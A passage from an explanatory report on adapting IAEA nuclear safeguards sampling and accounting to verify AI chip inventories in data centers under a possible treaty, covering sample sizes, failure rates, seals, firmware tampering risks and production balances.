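2. They test the other servers in the same rack, in case the operator replaced several together.
3. They draw a follow-up sample from the rest of the site, as the IAEA does.

The follow-up could reasonably cover 410 chips, which would bring the total to the 456 needed for a goal amount of 100. If all 410 are correct, the IAEA's method lowers the upper limit on false chips from about 1,700 to about 180. At 1.5 hours per server, the follow-up would take two pairs of inspectors about seven weeks, so the inspectorate would probably send a larger team.

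If the operator's explanation is still inadequate, the inspectors may need more access than a routine visit allows. Under comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA can request a *special inspection* when the information from the state, including its explanations, isn't enough for the agency to do its job. A special inspection can involve more work than the routine limit permits, access to additional information or locations, or both. The IAEA has to consult the state first. An agreement on chips would need a similar provision, with a short deadline for consultation, because the operator could use the delay to put the missing chips back.

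## Which nuclear assumptions hold in a data center

The plan for 20,000 H100s uses the IAEA's formulas unchanged, but the IAEA developed them for uranium and plutonium. Some of the assumptions behind them suit chips better than nuclear material, while others need repair or fail:

| Assumption | Nuclear material | Data center | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items are separate and keep their identity | True in fuel stores, not in plants that process powder or solution | True | Holds |
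| Items in a stratum hold equal amounts | Often only roughly | Nearly true for chips of one model | Improves |
| Physics determines the goal amount | Largely true | Policy determines it | Needs regular revision |
| The inventory stands still | True for months in a fuel store | Chips fail every day | Repairable |
| A seal preserves an earlier result | True | True for hardware, not for software | Partly holds |
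| The item can't help the cheater | True, though a thief can build dummies | False firmware can change a chip's answers | Fails |
| The list covers everything | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Fails in both |

### Separate items of nearly equal value

In a plant that processes loose nuclear material, measurement error can hide a theft. The IAEA expects the accounts of a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel to balance with a standard deviation of 1%. If the plant handled 1,000 kg of plutonium between two inventories, one standard deviation would be 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. The operator also has to estimate how much material stays in pipes and filters, mostly from models of the equipment.

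A data center has no such margin. Inspectors can count its chips exactly, and they can investigate a discrepancy of even one.

Chips of one model are also nearly interchangeable, so an operator gains little by choosing the fastest H100s to steal, whereas a plutonium thief can gain more by choosing the fullest cans. If the stolen chips were all 5% faster than average, the operator would need 953 to collect 1,000 H100-equivalents, and the required sample would rise only from 46 to 49.

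Serial numbers give chip inspectors another advantage. The operator of a plutonium plant usually numbers the cans it fills with powder, so inspectors depend on the operator's records for each can's history. Nvidia numbers its chips before a data center operator receives them, so inspectors can compare the operator's list with records that the operator doesn't control.

### A goal amount set by policy

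Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but there is no comparable minimum number of chips for a dangerous training run.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they propose a cautious limit of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had already exceeded that limit with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training, as had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10^24.

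The draft treaty would limit the size of training runs and also restrict research on algorithms, because better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests updating the limit so that it still covers high-risk development.

Faster chips also require larger samples. If the operator replaced all 20,000 H100s with chips twice as fast, 500 of them would provide 1,000 H100-equivalents, and the sample would rise from 46 to 92. If better algorithms also halved the computing needed for a prohibited run, the sample would rise to 184.

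The parties to an agreement could manage this by giving the goal amount an expiry date and deciding in advance who can revise it. Recalculating the sample takes minutes, but persuading a country to accept four times as many tests could take much longer.

### Chips fail and get replaced

The inventory list for a nuclear fuel store can stay accurate for months, but chip replacements can make a large data center's list wrong the same day it is made.

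*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s. GPU problems caused 58.7% of them. With eight chips per server, that is about 3.8 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives a lower rate of 2.3 interruptions for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs' memory and computing circuits caused about 32% of those interruptions.

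These figures count interruptions, not replaced chips. Technicians can often fix a fault by restarting the server, and they may replace some chips during maintenance without interrupting a job. The last two rows of this table assume that every interruption caused by a chip led to a replacement, so they probably overstate the rate. All three rows apply to the 20,000-chip site and assume that its records are a month behind:

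| Basis | Chips replaced per year | Wrong entries at any time | Chance that a sample of 46 includes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| American supercomputing center | 90 | 7 or 8 | 1.7% |
| Job on 32,000 GPUs | 660 | 55 | 12% |
| Llama 3 | 2,000 | 170 | 32% |

At the failure rate in the middle row, a mismatch would be much weaker evidence of cheating. If one site in 100 had diverted 1,000 chips, the chance that a site with a mismatch had diverted chips would be only about 7%, compared with 35% at the lowest failure rate.

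Failure rates from one site may not apply to another. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research computer, and found GPU memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. But memory was the leading cause of interruptions in the job on 32,000 GPUs. An inspectorate should therefore estimate the number of innocent mismatches from each site's repair history.

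Failures are also often concentrated in a few servers. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of cluster reliability, cites earlier work in which a small proportion of servers caused most of the recurring failures. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions to seven servers. So an inspector who finds three replacements in one server shouldn't assume that the operator is hiding something.

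### Spares, repairs and slow chips

Operators keep spare servers so that a failure doesn't stop work for long. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a language model trained on 480 GPUs in 60 servers, with four more servers kept as spares. Whenever a server failed, the team replaced it with a spare, which changed the location of eight chips at once.

*Story of Two GPUs* projects that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to handle failures. For a site with 20,000 working chips, that would mean 1,000 to 4,000 spares, at least as many as the goal amount. An operator could divert them without slowing any current work. The spares therefore belong on the list, preferably in a separate stratum, which would add at most ten tests.

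Some failed hardware leaves the building. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month and often needed its suppliers to make the repairs. If those rates applied to whole servers, up to 125 of the 2,500 servers at the example site would fail in a month. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that one operator cut the average time to return a server to use from about 56 hours to five. The five-hour figure assumes replacements are immediately available, and waiting for outside repairs was the main cause of delay.

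Inspectors could handle these changes with a frozen list and repair records:

1. At an agreed hour, the operator stops moving chips and gives the inspectors a signed list. Only then do they draw the sample.
2. If a chip fails during the inspection, technicians can replace it, but they record the change and keep the old chip in a sealed box.
3. For each earlier replacement, the operator provides both serial numbers, the slot, the date and the destination of the old chip.
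4. Inspectors compare these records with receipts from the repair company or the manufacturer.

Similarly, the IAEA can use seals or cameras to "freeze" nuclear material until inspectors can measure it, and it matches each plant's shipments with the receipts at their destination. A data center operator could also keep the list accurate between inspections. If the operator recorded each replacement within a day, the chance of an innocent mismatch in the middle row of the table would fall from 12% to about 0.4%.

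An operator could also falsify repair records to hide diverted chips. With 90 real failures a year, it could report 660 and divert the other 570 chips. Inspectors couldn't detect this from paperwork alone, so they would have to see the broken chips or confirm that the manufacturer had received them.

Some chips become slower without failing. *MCCL* (2026) describes such "fail-slow" hardware as harder to detect than a complete breakdown. The list should include known faults so that inspectors don't mistake a fail-slow chip for a bias defect.

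Even healthy chips vary in speed during the day. Llama 3's training speed changed by 1% to 2% with the time of day, because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clock speeds. Inspectors could allow for this by running their reference chip in the same hall and at the same time as the chips they are testing.

### Seals and cameras

Seals and cameras work best when nobody needs to touch the items. A camera at a spent fuel pond can record for weeks without any assembly being moved. At the failure rate of the job on 32,000 GPUs, the example site would have four or five hardware-related interruptions a day. If a technician had to open a sealed server each time, the inspectorate would have to replace about 1,600 seals a year.

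Sealing the spare servers and putting cameras at the exits might be more practical. At some nuclear sites, the IAEA uses software that compares the movements the operator declares with those its own equipment detects. A data center could match each opening of a rack or exit to a repair record, and an inspector would review only the openings without one.

Exits are harder to monitor for chips than for plutonium. Radiation detectors at a doorway can reveal nuclear material inside a bag, but a switched-off chip emits nothing distinctive. Guards would have to search bags or X-ray them.

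A seal also preserves less information in a data center. If the seal on a can of plutonium is intact, inspectors can still use their earlier measurement, adjusted for predictable radioactive decay. An intact seal on a server is good evidence that the same chips are inside, but the operator can still change the software over the network, so inspectors have to check the firmware again.

Brief gaps in surveillance are easier to recover from in a data center than in a nuclear facility, as long as the operator can't bring diverted chips back before inspectors draw a new sample. When a camera fails or a seal breaks, the IAEA may have to measure the nuclear material again, which can take days of scanning in a spent fuel pond. In a data center, inspectors can freeze the list of chips and draw a new sample of 46.

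### One false firmware image can defeat every test

Nobody can change the radiation that plutonium emits, so a thief needs a convincing dummy for every item he empties. A running chip, however, reports its model, memory and temperature through firmware, so an operator who can install false firmware can control those reports. Developing the first false version might be difficult, but copying it to the other 19,999 chips would take almost no extra work.

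Attestation can detect altered firmware only if the keys are secure and the manufacturer is honest. A timed workload can't identify a fast chip if the firmware has slowed it down.

The inspection plan allowed for a trick that works on every false chip or on none, and false firmware is such a trick. If q is the chance that the operator has it and P₀ is the detection probability otherwise, the overall detection probability is:

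P = (1 − q) × P₀

For the sample of 46 chips, P₀ is about 91%. If q is 20%, P is about 72%. Testing all 20,000 chips would raise P to only 80%. For a 90% chance of detection, q must be no more than 10%, however many chips inspectors test.

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, because one fault disables many safeguards that seem separate. A badly calibrated scale similarly introduces a shared error into many measurements, but inspectors can correct much of that error by weighing a reference drum. Testing a reference chip wouldn't reveal the operator's false firmware, because the reference chip would run genuine firmware. The false firmware could also be designed to detect an inspection and operate normally until the inspection ended.

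Under IAEA rules, inspectors can't draw independent conclusions from the data of one of the agency's own instruments if someone has compromised a component critical to its security. In an electronic test, the operator's chip is effectively part of the instrument. By the same standard, inspectors shouldn't rely on a chip's report about itself until they have verified its firmware.

### Evidence from outside the chip

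Adding a second test that doesn't depend on the firmware helps more than enlarging the sample. If the second test had only a 50% chance of revealing the diversion, and its errors were independent of those in the first, adding it to the 46 firmware-dependent tests would raise the detection probability from 72% to 86%. Running the firmware-dependent test on every chip would raise it by less.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes several ways to check how data centers use their chips. Devices on the network cables could record data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. Inspectors could add some of this equipment to existing data centers, but much of it still needs development and testing against determined attackers. Whistleblowers and staff interviews need less new technology, though their value depends on how many people know about the cheating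 and how loyal those people are.

Chips, power meters and network devices are independent sources of evidence only if the operator can't defeat them together. If the same technicians maintain all three, bribing or threatening a few people could compromise them all.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes giving each future AI chip a security processor that checks what the chip does. If rival groups of countries didn't trust one processor, each group could make its own, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A false version of one processor would then not be enough to defeat the check. But both groups would still have to trust the enclosure that protects the comparison, or put one group's enclosure inside the other's.

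Inspectors would also randomly select one in every 1,000 finished devices for detailed testing. This would give a 63% chance of selecting at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000. Testing three in every 1,000 would raise that chance to about 95%. The laboratory would still have to recognise the flaw, and factory tests couldn't reveal firmware that an operator changed after delivery.

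### Comparing the inventory with production

Production records are another check that firmware in a data center can't falsify. The IAEA calculates how much material should be present by taking the previous inventory, adding what arrived or was produced, and subtracting what left or was lost. Inspectors could do the same for all the chips in a country.

Suppose a country starts the year with 100,000 declared chips, receives 30,000, and exports or destroys 2,000. It should then have 128,000. If its data centers list only 127,400, 600 are missing, and inspectors can use their serial numbers to look up where each one was last recorded. In a plutonium plant, a discrepancy of the same proportion could be measurement error.

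New chips are also easier to account for than new plutonium. Reactors create plutonium as they run, and their operators calculate the amount instead of weighing it. Data centers can't create chips, and only a few factories in the world make the most advanced ones.

The accounting is less exact inside a chip factory. A wafer, the disc of silicon from which dies are cut, holds about 60 dies the size of the H100's, and some are faulty. If a factory processed 10,000 wafers and reported that 60% of the dies worked when 65% did, 30,000 good dies would be missing from its records. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests placing cameras and permanent representatives from each major group of countries at factories that make the security processors. Inspectors would need similar oversight of the factories that make AI chips, including proof that rejected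 dies had been destroyed.

The starting inventory would be another weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a million chips are unaccounted for, so a balance started today could contain a large error. That error would matter less as new, fully recorded chips replaced the old ones.

### Sites that nobody declared

Sampling can't find an undeclared site, whether nuclear or data center. In every case Baker found where the IAEA's earlier system missed secret facilities, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon, but not because of the sampling plans.

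Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centers, which may be hard to find. The supply chain for advanced chips is easier to monitor because it is narrow.

A production balance could show that chips are missing even if nobody knows where they went. Inspectors would then have a reason to examine power records, question the last declared owner or request access to a suspicious building. Even if the balance showed no missing chips, a secret site could still contain chips that its operator had taken from a declared data center without changing the list. Sampling the declared inventory is designed to detect such removals.
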